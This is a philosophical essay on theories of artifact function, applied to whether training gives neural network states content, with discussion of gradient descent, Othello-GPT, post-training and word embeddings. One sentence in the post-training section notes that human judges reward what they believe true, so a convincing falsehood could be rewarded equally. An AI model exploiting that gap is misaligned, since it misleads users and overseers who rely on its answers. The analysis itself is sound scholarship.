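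New inventions are the best case for the theory. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga uses the example of Gideon Sundback's first zipper, which was for joining two edges of cloth before any other zipper existed. Even an early prototype that jammed would have had this function. Sundback could sensibly have thought that it was for joining edges but did not work yet.

Some artifacts have a function even though they never work. The nazar is an eye-shaped amulet that people in many countries wear as protection against the evil eye. In 2013 Ali Razeghi announced that he had built a time machine, and newspapers questioned whether it worked but not what it was for. Beth Preston, a philosopher of material culture, calls a function "phantom" when neither the item nor anything else of its kind has ever been able to perform it. Intentionalists can easily explain phantom functions, because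 people can intend a thing to do something impossible as long as they don't realise it is impossible.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that intentionalism is incompatible with a scientific view of the world. A maker's goals may be among the causes of an object's shape, but Eaton says that putting those goals into an inanimate thing would take "magic or something like it". Intentionalists don't need the goals to be in the object, however. A vase is a wedding present because someone gave it with a certain intention, even though that intention isn't inside the vase. Eaton's own theory makes function depend on an object's history, which isn't inside the object either. Eaton also imagines a Martian archaeologist who finds two physically indistinguishable objects on a ruined Earth and cannot tell from their physical properties alone what either is for. The example shows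 that function depends on something outside the object, but that something could be an intention.

Eaton's historical examples are more damaging. When Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, he wanted it for dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying. Music was almost an afterthought, and he still resisted it when he entered the phonograph business ten years later. Other inventions were accidental. Teflon came from a botched attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to treat malaria. The popsicle exists because Frank Epperson left a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night.

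An intentionalist can reply that users' intentions count too. Somebody noticed what Teflon could do and intended to use it for that, and phonograph owners wanted music. But that makes it hard to distinguish what a thing is for from what someone happens to use it for. Eaton describes a person who uses one fork exclusively to scrape burnt food off pans. The fork is still for carrying food to the mouth, but if every user's intention confers a function, scraping pans is equally its function. If only the maker's intention counts, a phonograph is still a dictation machine. To avoid both results, an intentionalist has to find a relevant difference among the intentions themselves.

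### What people have kept making it for

On the etiological theory, an artifact's function is the effect that led people to keep reproducing things of its kind. Corkscrews are for removing corks because earlier corkscrews did so and people therefore made more of them. The makers usually had intentions, but on this theory the function comes from the history of successful performance and copying.

Eaton's main example is the table fork, which nobody invented at a particular moment. The first forks had two widely spaced prongs for holding meat steady while someone carved and served it. Later forks had three and then four tines, which were better for carrying food to the mouth. People also use forks to whisk eggs, crimp pie crusts and scratch their backs, but they do not keep making forks for these reasons. A fork in a shop window has the function of spearing food and carrying it to the mouth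 even though nobody has used it yet.

The theory also explains why an artifact's function can differ from its usual behaviour. Eaton cites a survey in which people lost three of every ten paper clips and used only one in ten to hold papers together. Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire. But paper clips are still for holding papers together, and extinguishers for putting out fires, because that is why people make them.

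An artifact can also have a function that nobody intended. The sociologist Robert Merton called an effect a latent function if it helps a social system to adapt or hold together but nobody intends or recognises it. Artiga's example is a totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, although no one in the tribe consciously means it to. On the etiological theory, this effect is a function of the pole only if it helps to explain why the tribe kept making poles. Perhaps tribes with poles stayed together and so kept up their customs, but this historical hypothesis would need evidence.

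Griffiths's *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (1993) gives an example that depends less on speculation about whole societies. Suppose a community makes a tool in various shapes over many generations. One shape works better because it is better balanced, so people copy it more often, and eventually it becomes standard. They may never notice that balance is the reason. Griffiths concludes that the shape has the function of balancing the tool, because balance explains why tools now have that shape. A badly made tool may have the shape and still not balance.

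New kinds of artifacts, such as the first zipper, are a serious difficulty for the theory because they are not copies of anything. Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes pressed this point in a 2003 paper that Artiga calls a landmark. Biologists have a well-developed theory of how organisms came to have their traits, but there is no equally accepted theory for artifacts. Vermaas and Houkes also insist that a theory of function must cover innovative artifacts. The first telephone was for transmitting sound, so a theory is wrong if it implies that it had no function until someone copied it.

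Phantom functions are another difficulty for the view that an artifact's function is the effect that explains why people copy it. No amulet has ever warded off the evil eye, so that can't be why people copy them. A defender might say that people copy amulets because wearing one is reassuring, and that reassurance is the function. But then an amulet that reassures its wearer works, and sceptics who say that amulets don't work are mistaken, which seems to misdescribe their disagreement with believers.

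Griffiths has a better answer, based on the tapered tail of an old racing car. Its designers thought the taper would reduce drag, but their theory of drag was false, and neither the tail nor any of the designs it came from ever reduced drag. Griffiths extends selection to cover a designer's choice among imagined alternatives. The designers chose the tapered tail because it did better than its rivals in the conditions they imagined. This accounts for both the tail and new inventions, but only by relying partly on the designers' beliefs. The selection account began as an alternative to intentions, but it now relies on them when there is no history of real performance.

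### What it contributes now

On the role-function theory, an artifact's function is the role it plays in a system, whatever anyone intended. Robert Cummins, who proposed the theory in 1975, started from how scientists explain complicated systems. As Griffiths describes the method, they explain a capacity of the whole by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts. For example, a pump moves water because one part pushes the water and another stops it flowing back.

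For a whole artifact, the relevant system is something larger, such as a kitchen or a workshop. The theory easily accounts for new artifacts that work, since the first zipper to hold a jacket closed was already contributing to a larger system. It also covers improvised uses. Preston points out that a dinner plate can serve as a saucer under a potted plant or, in a stack, as a weight to press water out of tofu. The plate does catch the drips or press the tofu, whatever its manufacturer intended.

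But the theory gives functions to too many things. If a bit of dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to let water through in only one direction, it has the role function of a valve. Millikan replies by distinguishing having a function from functioning as something. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose. The theory also gives functions to too few things, because role functions leave little room for failure. Millikan explains in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that a defective can opener may be unable to open a can even when forced, yet its function is still to open cans.

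In their basic forms, the theories handle the test cases as follows.

| Case | Intentionalist | Etiological | Role-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working zipper | Has a function at once | No function until people copy it | Has a function once it holds something closed |
| Amulet or time machine | Has a function | No function | No function |
| Totem pole that unites a tribe | No such function | Has it if the effect helps explain why people kept making poles | Has the function |
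| Teflon, an accidental invention | Has a function once someone intends a use for it | Has a function once people make more of it for what it does | Has a function once it contributes to something |
| Broken can opener | Has a function | Has a function | No function |

Of the cases in the table, intentionalism fails only with the totem pole. But the table leaves out the fork used to scrape a pan, and intentionalism too readily counts scraping as a function of that fork. Several philosophers have tried to combine theories.

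### Functions that pass from maker to product

Millikan explains novelty by letting a thing inherit its function from whatever produced it. She uses the term "proper function" for what a thing is supposed to do. Leaving out some refinements, an item has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. This is a *direct* proper function.
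2. The item is the product of a device that has the function of bringing about F and normally does so by producing something like this item. This is a *derived* proper function.

A chameleon on an unusual background may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been. Selection cannot have favoured that shade, but it did favour the mechanism that produced it, which hides chameleons by changing their skin colour. The new shade therefore has the derived function of hiding this chameleon.

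Millikan thinks evolution has given intentions the direct function of producing whatever will accomplish their purposes. So if someone sets out to build a can opener on an entirely new principle, the result has the derived function of opening cans, even if it never opens one. Most artifacts have functions of both kinds. A screwdriver has the direct function of turning screws, because that is why people keep making screwdrivers. When a carpenter picks one up to drive a particular screw, her purpose also gives it the derived function of driving that screw.

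In Millikan's sense, a derived function need not involve derived intentionality, though the shared word "derived" could suggest otherwise. The screwdriver has its derived function because of what the carpenter's intention is about, so any content based on that function would come from her. The chameleon's new shade has its derived function because of a mechanism in the skin. That mechanism has no thoughts, so the shade inherits a function from it but no content.

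Preston regards derived functions as a confused notion, but Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every theory based on selected effects needs them, partly to explain how representations can have new contents. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) also objects that intentions may well have biological functions, but it does not follow that they are purposeful only because of those functions. This objection threatens Millikan's attempt to explain all purposes biologically. It is less of a threat to the idea that a can opener inherits a function from an intention, because one can accept that idea without agreeing on where the intention's own purpose comes from.

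### Preston's pluralism

Preston proposes that artifacts have two kinds of function. She takes direct proper functions from Millikan and adopts Cummins's role functions under the name "system functions". A plate's proper function is to hold food, but it may also have the system function of catching drips. Her account thus distinguishes what a thing is for from what someone happens to use it for, which intentionalists have trouble doing.

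She leaves intentions out deliberately. People intend to make plates only in cultures that already have plates, and they think of putting one under a potted plant only where there are also potted plants. In her view, people's purposes and their artifacts reproduce together, so it makes no sense to ask which came first. She is probably right about plates. But even if a culture causes its members' intentions, those intentions may still be what gives the plates their function. Sundback's culture had buttons and hooks, which no doubt helped give him the idea of a zipper, but something must still have given the first working zipper its function.

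Preston can say that a first zipper that works has a system function, but on her view a prototype that doesn't work and an amulet have neither kind of function. According to Artiga, Preston sees the appeal of recognizing phantom functions but gives them up because she thinks no theory can satisfy every requirement. Denying a function to a failed prototype may be tolerable, but it is harder to accept for amulets, fertility charms and useless medicines, which are common and which people make for definite purposes. Artiga also objects that pluralism multiplies functions needlessly, because an ordinary hammer would have two, both of them driving nails.

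### Artiga's Dual-Aspect Theory

Artiga tries to keep what is right about intentions and about reproduction without saying that there are two kinds of function. According to his Dual-Aspect Theory, an object's effect F is a paradigm case of artifact function if and only if:

1. the object belongs to a type that people have reproduced at least partly because things of that type did F; and
2. some agent with control over the object designs it, produces it or intends to use it for doing F.

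An effect is a paradigm function if it meets both conditions, a marginal function if it meets only one, and not a function if it meets neither. Driving nails is a paradigm function of hammers. Protection from the evil eye is a marginal function of amulets because it meets only the second condition, and uniting the tribe is a marginal function of totem poles because it meets only the first. A rock that happens to block the wind has no function because that effect meets neither condition.

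Artiga's requirement of control keeps idle thoughts from creating functions. If he decides in his living room that the Eiffel Tower is for birds to nest in, the tower does not gain that function. But he understands control broadly. A gardener who leaves some plants uncut because his neighbour is allergic to them gives the plants the function of annoying the neighbour. Houkes and Vermaas also require some reason to think that the object could do its job, since otherwise a tea bag could have the function of taking someone to the moon. Artiga rejects this requirement, using the example of a homeopathic remedy that contains about one part duck offal to 10<sup>400</sup> parts water. Scientists who say that the remedy cannot cure anything assume that it is for curing illness and criticise it for failing to do so.

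Artiga says that an effect that meets only one condition is marginal because paradigm functions explain more. If you know what an umbrella is for, you can predict a lot about its shape, but you can predict hardly anything about an amulet's structure from its purpose. The nazar is an awkward example, since its protective purpose presumably has something to do with its eye shape. A seashell that someone uses as a horn is a better one. Its use may explain why it is on a shelf, but not why it exists or has that shape.

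Either of Artiga's two conditions is enough for a function, which might suggest that his theory is a form of pluralism. He compares it with an account of birds that mentions flight, feathers and eggs. Penguins don't fly, but this doesn't show that "bird" has two meanings. The two conditions also usually go together, because people mostly copy things that do what they want. The theory is less helpful when the conditions give an artifact different functions. Suppose an early phonograph plays music beautifully but muffles speech. It is a poor dictation machine by Edison's intention, but a good music player by the later history of copying. Ranking one function as more typical does not settle whether the muffled speech is a fault.

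Longy (2013), in *Artifacts and Organisms*, objects more strongly to combining the two sources. Longy argues that functions that come from selection are objective properties of a thing in a way that functions that come from intentions are not. Neither source covers every artifact, in Longy's view, but accepting both doesn't solve the problem, and we need a new etiological theory for both organisms and artifacts. To anyone who shares that worry, Artiga's single scale looks less unified, because it measures two rather different things.

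### From whole artifacts to their parts

Most writing on artifact function is about whole objects, such as zippers, amulets and totem poles. Writing on biological function is mostly about parts. As Artiga observes, it is natural to ask what a sparrow's beak is for but odd to ask what a sparrow is for. An internal state of a machine is more like the beak than the sparrow. Griffiths points out that nearly every detail of a car has a function, down to the last shim (a thin piece that fills a gap), and that a theory of artifact function has to explain how these functions relate to the car's function.

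A strict intentionalist would say that a part is for whatever someone intended it to do. Engineers often have such intentions. *Technological Explanations* describes a design process that leads to specifications for the whole artifact and each of its parts. The designers of a fuel gauge, for example, intended its float to follow the level of the petrol. But nobody intended the shape of Griffiths's tool to balance it, so on the strict view the shape is not for balancing it.

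An intentionalist could relax the theory and say that a part is for whatever it contributes to the intended use of the whole. This is a form of deployment function, which depends on what people design, deploy or use a thing for. The shape now has the function it lacked under the strict theory, but some things also get functions they shouldn't have. Eaton repeats an example from the philosopher Larry Wright in which a small nut comes loose in an engine, falls under the valve-adjustment screw and happens to correct a badly adjusted valve. The nut contributes to the engine's intended use, so the relaxed theory would make adjusting the valve its function, even though that is not what the nut is for.

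Role-function theorists would accept that adjusting the valve is the nut's function, and a mechanic does need to know what the nut is doing before taking it out. But if the nut slips again, it has only stopped contributing, not malfunctioned. Role functions also depend on which capacity of the whole we want to explain. Griffiths notes that a liver has the role function of housing parasites if we are explaining how an animal can die of them. The same component could therefore have different functions in two equally good explanations of the same machine.

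The etiological theory gives the more natural answer about both the balanced shape and the loose nut. People copied the shape because balanced tools worked better, but nobody has copied an engine because a loose nut had adjusted its valve. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the theory was first an account of the parts of organisms. It still has trouble with novelty, because it implies that a new kind of valve in a one-off machine has no function. Millikan's derived functions can help if the designer had some purpose for that valve. If she only wanted the machine to work, it is less clear what function the valve inherits.

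Copying also preserves features that do nothing. Someone who copies a well-balanced tool may also copy the pattern on its handle. The pattern has been copied for as long as the shape, but it was not part of why people chose that tool. To find out which features have functions, we have to ask what would have happened without them. If people would have copied an unbalanced tool just as often, balance was not why they chose it either.

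Artiga would call the shape's function marginal because nobody intended it. But his reason for calling the amulet's function marginal does not apply here, since balance explains the tool's form as well as keeping off rain explains an umbrella's. His other reason is that when nobody intended a function, people may not know what it is. This makes the function harder to discover, but it is a weak reason to call the function itself marginal.

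People's intentions are still relevant to the shape's function. Griffiths thinks that a part's function contributes to the reproduction of the whole artifact by helping the artifact fulfil its intended use. People wanted a tool that was good for some task, and they copied the tools that did it well. Their intentions for the whole tool guided the copying, but which feature the copying favoured, and for which effect, depended on how the tools performed.

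## How could training give an internal state its content?

The toolmakers who copied the better-balanced tools gave the tool's shape a function without ever thinking about balance. On the training-history account, the small corrections made during training give a neural network's internal states functions in a similar way.

The account has four steps:

1. An internal state carries information about some condition. In other words, the condition is more likely (or less likely) when the state occurs than it is in general.
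2. Later processing uses the state, in the sense that the network's output depends on it.
3. Because this dependence lowers the error, training strengthens or keeps the weights that produce the state and pass it on.
4. The state therefore has the function of carrying that information. If it occurs when the condition does not hold, it misrepresents.

Researchers can examine a finished network to find out whether a state carries information and whether the output depends on it, but they need to know the network's training history to explain why it has the weights it has.

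### A learner with two cues

Suppose a coin tester has two sensors. Sensor A reads +1 if the coin is heavy and −1 if it is light. Sensor B reads +1 if the coin is shiny and −1 if it is dull. Each reading is equally common, and the two sensors are independent. In training, every heavy coin is genuine and every light one is a slug, so the correct verdict (+1 for genuine, −1 for a slug) always equals A. The tester's output is

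y = a·A + b·B,

where a and b are adjustable weights that both start at 0.1. The loss, which training reduces, is half the squared error, ½(y − A)².

For a single coin, the loss grows with a at the rate (y − A)·A and with b at the rate (y − A)·B. A² and B² are always 1, and A·B averages zero, so over all the coins these rates average a − 1 and b. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.5, the expected updates are

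new a = a − 0.5(a − 1)

new b = b − 0.5b.

| | a | b | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| After one update | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1025 |
| After two updates | 0.775 | 0.025 | 0.0256 |

The weights are approaching 1 and 0. Training has selected reliance on sensor A because A predicts the verdict. A reading of +1 from A raises the probability that the coin is genuine from ½ to 1, while the same reading from B leaves it at ½. If shine had matched genuineness instead, the first update would have produced weights of 0.05 and 0.55. If a coin's weight had matched the verdict for only 90 per cent of coins, a would have settled at 0.8. How well A predicts the verdict therefore explains the value of a, and an etiological function requires this kind of explanation.

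After two updates, shine still has a slight influence on the output, but only because b started at 0.1 and has not yet shrunk to zero. This influence has no function, just as the pattern on the tool's handle had none. The calculation also leaves open whether A's state now has the function of indicating heaviness or genuineness, since the two always coincided in training.

Both sensors carried their information before training began, so training only set how much the output relied on each. In a deep network, training also shapes the internal states themselves. For example, a unit h could sit between the sensors and the output, with h = u·A + v·B, y = w·h, and all three weights starting at 0.5. One expected update at the same learning rate changes u to 0.6875, v to 0.4375 and w to 0.625. The unit becomes more sensitive to heaviness and less sensitive to shine, and the output depends more on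 the unit.

The loss changes at an average rate of w(w·u − 1) with respect to u and w²·v with respect to v. Both rates are zero when w is zero, so training adjusts what the unit responds to only if the output depends on the unit. This differs from Dretske's example of the rat, whose brain state correlated with the light before the rat had learned anything. Shea thinks Dretske's account needs widening for this reason. He allows a state's correlation with the world to develop along with its use, and mentions the training of artificial networks as an example.

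### What has the function?

Shea's version of the account starts with the task functions of a whole system. An output must meet two conditions to be a task function. First, the system must produce it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances. Second, either natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to an organism's survival must have stabilized the output, or someone must have deliberately designed the system to produce it.

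Design thus counts as a source of functions alongside learning, even though it cannot explain underived content. Different sources can also give the same thing different functions. In Shea's example, someone uses a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark, although evolution favoured glowing for other reasons.

Task functions belong to the outputs of the whole system, so a component gets its content less directly. On Shea's account, a component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps explain, without relying on another correlation, how the system performs its task. The frog's state correlates with small dark things, but this explains how frogs got fed only if we add that small dark things were usually food. The state's correlation with food explains it without that addition, so Shea prefers food as the content.

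Shea applies the idea to ALCOVE, a neural network model from 1992 that sorts objects into two categories. Its input units respond to features such as size and brightness, and each unit in its middle layer responds to one particular object. The output units determine whether the object goes into box A or box B. When a middle unit is active, it is more likely that certain features are present, that a particular object is there, that the object belongs to category A, and that it will end up in box A. Shea thinks the unit represents the particular object. His reason is that ALCOVE first identifies the object and then assigns it to a category, and we would miss this if we took both the middle and the output units to represent the category.

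As a rough test for content, Shea also suggests asking which of a state's correlations would improve performance most if it were stronger. This test can't be used to decide between object and category in ALCOVE's middle layer. Confusing two objects in the same category never puts either in the wrong box, so a stronger correlation with the object would help no more than a stronger correlation with the category. To decide between them, we have to know how the network does its task.

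Step 4 is therefore closer to Dretske's view, on which the state itself has the function of indicating something. For Shea, the function is sorting the objects, and the middle unit gets its content from its part in the sorting. Relatedly, Landau and Keren question whether it is coherent to ask what a model's states represent apart from any task.

Shea (2003) argued in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that the content of a neural network's states depends partly on the circumstances in which the network developed. Shea thought one could give up this dependence, but would then have less reason to ascribe content to the network at all.

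### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Training in these examples uses gradient descent, which differs from natural selection in two ways. Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error, whereas mutations are random. Natural selection also works on a population in which some variants leave more copies than others, but there is only one coin tester, and it never competed with a version whose weight was 0.3. One might therefore object that training does not select anything and so cannot give anything an etiological function.

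In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reply to the point about direction. They regard training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They think it does not matter that the changes are not random, because natural selection and training are both optimization processes, and each creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

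This argument is incomplete. Water running down a hillside always moves in a direction that lowers its potential energy, but it has no goal of reaching the valley and does nothing abnormal when it collects in a hollow. The water lacks the right kind of history, because no earlier effect of its being in the valley explains why it is there. The coin tester's weights have such a history. For each coin, the correction to weight a is proportional to (y − A)·A, the tester's actual error multiplied by sensor A's actual reading. The weight's present value therefore results from how earlier outputs that relied on that sensor turned out.

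Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect of its being there that also explains why it is there. Shea thinks this definition is too broad. A leaky gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to mend it, but poisoning people is not the hose's function. Shea therefore lists a few specific sources of function, including learning from feedback. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, then making the parent smile is a function of the clapping, even though there is only one child and nothing has been copied. If learning can be a source of functions in its own right, a defender of the training-history account does not have to show that training closely resembles evolution.

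Gradient descent raises a subtler difficulty, because it calculates what a slight change in a weight would do without trying it. The value 0.55 replaced 0.1 before any tester with a weight of 0.55 had judged a coin. An etiological function is supposed to depend on what has happened, not on what would happen. But the tester soon uses the new weight, and the next correction depends on the errors it makes with that weight. Shea's notion of learning also covers near misses. Someone who reaches for a target and lands close to it may be more likely to hit it next time, although she has never hit it before.

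Gradient descent compares alternatives that nobody has built, as the designers of Griffiths's racing car did. The designers relied on a false theory of drag, but the comparison in gradient descent comes from actual errors on training examples and does not depend on what anyone believes.

An engineer could instead train the coin tester by making small random changes to its weights and keeping only those that reduce the loss. This process is much more like natural selection than gradient descent is. It will probably take longer, but it too will bring the weights close to 1 and 0, again because heaviness predicts the verdict and shine does not. It would be strange if sensor A's state acquired a function this way but not through gradient descent. Reserving the word "selection" for populations would not show that gradient descent cannot produce functions.

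Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, asks how neural networks differ from PID controllers, simple feedback devices that might hold an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers tune these controllers too. A controller's internal states are there because they guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success, just as they do with a neural network.

Training a network may not differ much from tuning a controller by trial and error. If an engineer tries various settings and keeps the one that works best, the controller's internal states have a history of trial and error, and the account implies that some of them have content. A person judges success in both training and tuning, but this doesn't matter, because she can cause a state to have its content without her intentions being what gives it that content, as the experimenter did with the rat. If the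 engineer instead calculates the settings in advance, any functions they have come from her intentions. Anyone who accepts this has to accept that very simple devices can have contentful states, which is easier if we remember that content requires neither understanding nor consciousness.

### The argument from post-training

The account is harder to apply to a language model, because its original training objective is to predict text. Predicting words seems to concern how words go together, so it is unclear how it could give a model any function that concerns the world. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports that Patrick Butlin argued in 2021, on roughly this ground, that language models' outputs are not meaningful. Butlin has since changed his position.

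Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that training can nevertheless produce states about the world. One concerns post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Engineers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Human judges then compare pairs of responses, and the engineers adjust the model's weights to make the preferred response more probable and the other less probable. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate model to predict the judges' preferences and then rewards the language model for responses the judges are predicted to prefer. Another, direct preference optimization, adjusts the probabilities without a separate model of preferences.

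Coelho Mollo and Millière simplify by imagining judges who care only about factual accuracy. Suppose the judges compare two fluent responses, one giving Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other giving Sydney. The responses differ in quality only because of a fact about Australia. If training strengthens the weights behind the first response, it favours internal states that carry information about such facts. These states then have the function of carrying that information, even if the model still makes mistakes. However, the judges can reward only what they believe to be true, so a false answer that convinces them could do equally well.

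Grindrod objects that post-training is too marginal to make this difference. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before any fine-tuning, and their impressive performance is the reason people ask whether their states have meaning. He finds it odd that a relatively minor procedure should turn out to separate systems with meaningful states from systems without them. (He doesn't conclude that the outputs are meaningless. He thinks that they can be meaningful because the model uses words from an existing language, whether or not it has contentful internal states.)

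Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that producing impressive outputs is separate from having states with content. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complicated system might do impressive things without any. They appeal to post-training because it introduces a standard of correctness that involves the world, not because it explains what models can do. This seems right, since state Q of Dennett's coin detector came to mean something different when the detector moved to Panama, though nothing inside it had changed.

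Post-training can give a state a new function only if it helps explain why the state is there. Suppose earlier training has brought a learner's weights to a = 1 and b = 0. Engineers now reward true answers, and cue A happens to give the true answer every time. The error is zero on every example, so the weights don't change. The engineers have introduced a new standard for the output, but it is hard to see how this second phase could have selected the state for anything. Real models make many mistakes during post-training, so it changes many of their weights. Even so, showing that a particular state owes its function to post-training requires evidence that post-training affected that state.

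### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training may sometimes be enough by itself to give an internal state its content. Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training, in which the network learns to predict text. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. When it rains, one person writes that the match is off and another that she forgot her umbrella. A network could memorise such sentences separately, or it could form a state that tracks what they have in common. Forming such a state takes fewer parameters and helps with sentences that weren't in the training data, so training should tend to favour it.

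They support this with a result by Delétang and colleagues that minimising prediction error is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text as efficiently as possible. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/2 takes 1. Better predictions therefore make a shorter file, and one way to shorten the file is to track whatever produced the regularities in the text. This shows that states that track hidden causes would be useful, but not that any actual network has them.

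The best-known evidence that training does give internal states content comes from Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues described in 2022. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a language model on lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to assign high probability to legal moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, there are too many possible games for it to have memorised the legal moves in each position. The researchers also left games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model did equally well on those games.

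Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are separate classifiers that receive only the model's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this result does not show that the model itself computes or uses the board. The activity might merely preserve the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe might learn the rules and compute the board from that list.

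To rule this out, the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different board, and the model's predictions changed to fit the new board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found a simpler code in the activity that marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

It makes sense that training favoured the simpler code, because the same weights have to predict both players' moves, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A state that stood for black discs would help only when combined with information about whose turn it was. On the training-history account, then, a state in Othello-GPT can have the content that a certain disc is mine. If a researcher alters the activity so that this state occurs when the disc is the opponent's,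 the state misrepresents the board, which explains why the model then predicts an illegal move.

These experiments examined a finished network, so the claim that its states are there because they helped with prediction is an inference, though a reasonable one. Training rewarded only prediction, and random weights would be unlikely to keep track of an Othello board by luck. A more serious limitation is that the list of moves completely determines the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello are like a language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. The model evidently tracks something more abstract than which move tends to follow which, but one could still call what it tracks a feature of the text.

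Ordinary writing, unlike a list of legal moves, contains falsehoods, and pre-training rewards a model for predicting those too. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore claim only that pre-training can produce states about the world in some restricted domains. Grindrod imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on it might predict its sentences very well, but no state of the model would be about the words' referents, because there are none. The example shows that good prediction does not guarantee content about the world, but prediction might still favour such content when the text comes from people describing their surroundings.

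Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that something like selection may occur while a trained model is answering. A model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, after seeing some colour words paired with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could give suitable codes for other colours. Perhaps the examples set up a temporary standard of success and the model's activity adjusts to meet it. But the weights do not change, and no part of the activity has to persist because it succeeded, so this process is a weaker candidate than training for a source of etiological functions.

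### Are word embeddings about words?

Fintan Mallory applies teleosemantics to a simpler kind of network and concludes that its contents concern language. According to Umeå University's announcement of a talk by Mallory, his test case is Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that produces embeddings (the vectors that stand for words inside a network) without the attention heads or fine-tuning of later language models. As Grindrod describes it, Word2Vec trains a small network to predict missing words from the surrounding text, and the weights between its input and middle layers then serve as the embeddings.

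Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Grindrod cites a finding that one version of the method is equivalent to compressing a large table of words and contexts. Each entry in the table depends on the pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(dog, bark) = log₂ [P(dog, bark) / (P(dog) × P(bark))].

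The value is 0 if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 3 if they occur together eight times as often.

Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the vector for "dog" is about the word "dog" and the words that appear around it, not about dogs. If a software fault swapped the vectors for "dog" and "invoice", each would misrepresent how its word is used, but the network would not misrepresent animals, because it had recorded nothing about them.

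Mallory also classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for representations that describe and direct at the same time. A hen's food call, for example, both indicates that there is food and brings her chicks to it. An embedding could similarly register a word's usual contexts and lead the rest of the network to predict the words that occur in them. Mallory adds that embeddings are iconic in Millikan's sense, because a change from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what they represent, just as a change in the angle of a honeybee's dance corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar. He distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so the two need not be about the same thing.

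Shea's condition on content helps explain why Mallory's conclusion is plausible for Word2Vec. The vector for "dog" helps with prediction because it carries information about which words occur near "dog". It may also carry information about dogs, but this helps only because facts about dogs affect what people write. The vector's correlation with nearby words explains the network's success without the further link to dogs.

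The same reasoning seems to count against content about the world in any model that has only learned to predict text. But as ALCOVE shows, a network's internal state can be about something different from what its output is about. Othello-GPT takes a list of moves and predicts the next one, yet we can't explain how it does this without mentioning the board. Similarly, whether a state in a language model is about the weather or only about weather reports may depend on how the model makes its predictions, which its training objective does not determine.

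### Cameras, robots and unfamiliar contents

Adding a camera does not automatically give a model content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. Its training rewards only this matching, so they doubt that its states have acquired the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching requires. They reach a similar conclusion about a language model connected to a robot's body. If the model's states have not changed in response to what the robot does, the body has added nothing to their training history.

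Their later post describes newer systems that the account applies to more directly. Google's Gemini Robotics models and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from combinations of images, language, bodily states and movements. In such a system, training can favour a state because it helps the robot act successfully. If a state helps a gripper close on a cup, its usefulness depends on where the cup is, not just on what people have written about cups.

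Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider systems that combine a language model with external memory, tools and the ability to run code. In these systems, it is unclear whether the model, one module or the whole arrangement has the content, and different parts may have acquired their contents through different histories. They add that a network's contents might not match any human concept, because the pressures on it in training were so unlike those on us. A researcher who looks only for familiar concepts could overlook such contents.

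Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, arguing that large models converge in how they arrange their internal states because they are all approximating the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between two models does not establish what either one represents. They also report that many of the similarities disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected in 2026 for chance similarities, which become more common in larger models. The similarities that remained were more local. Landau and Keren think that finding out what any of these states are about requires identifying the relevant states, tracing their effects inside the model and explaining how they contribute to success and failure.

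### Does the account assume what it should explain?

Theories of content, including teleosemantics, usually explain why a representation has one content rather than another. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that when these theories try to explain how a physical system with no representations first comes to have any, they rely at some point on concepts that apply only to systems already organized to represent things. One of Wu's examples is Dretske's theory, in which learning is supposed to give a state its function. Wu objects that this learning already requires a system with the right causal and functional organization.

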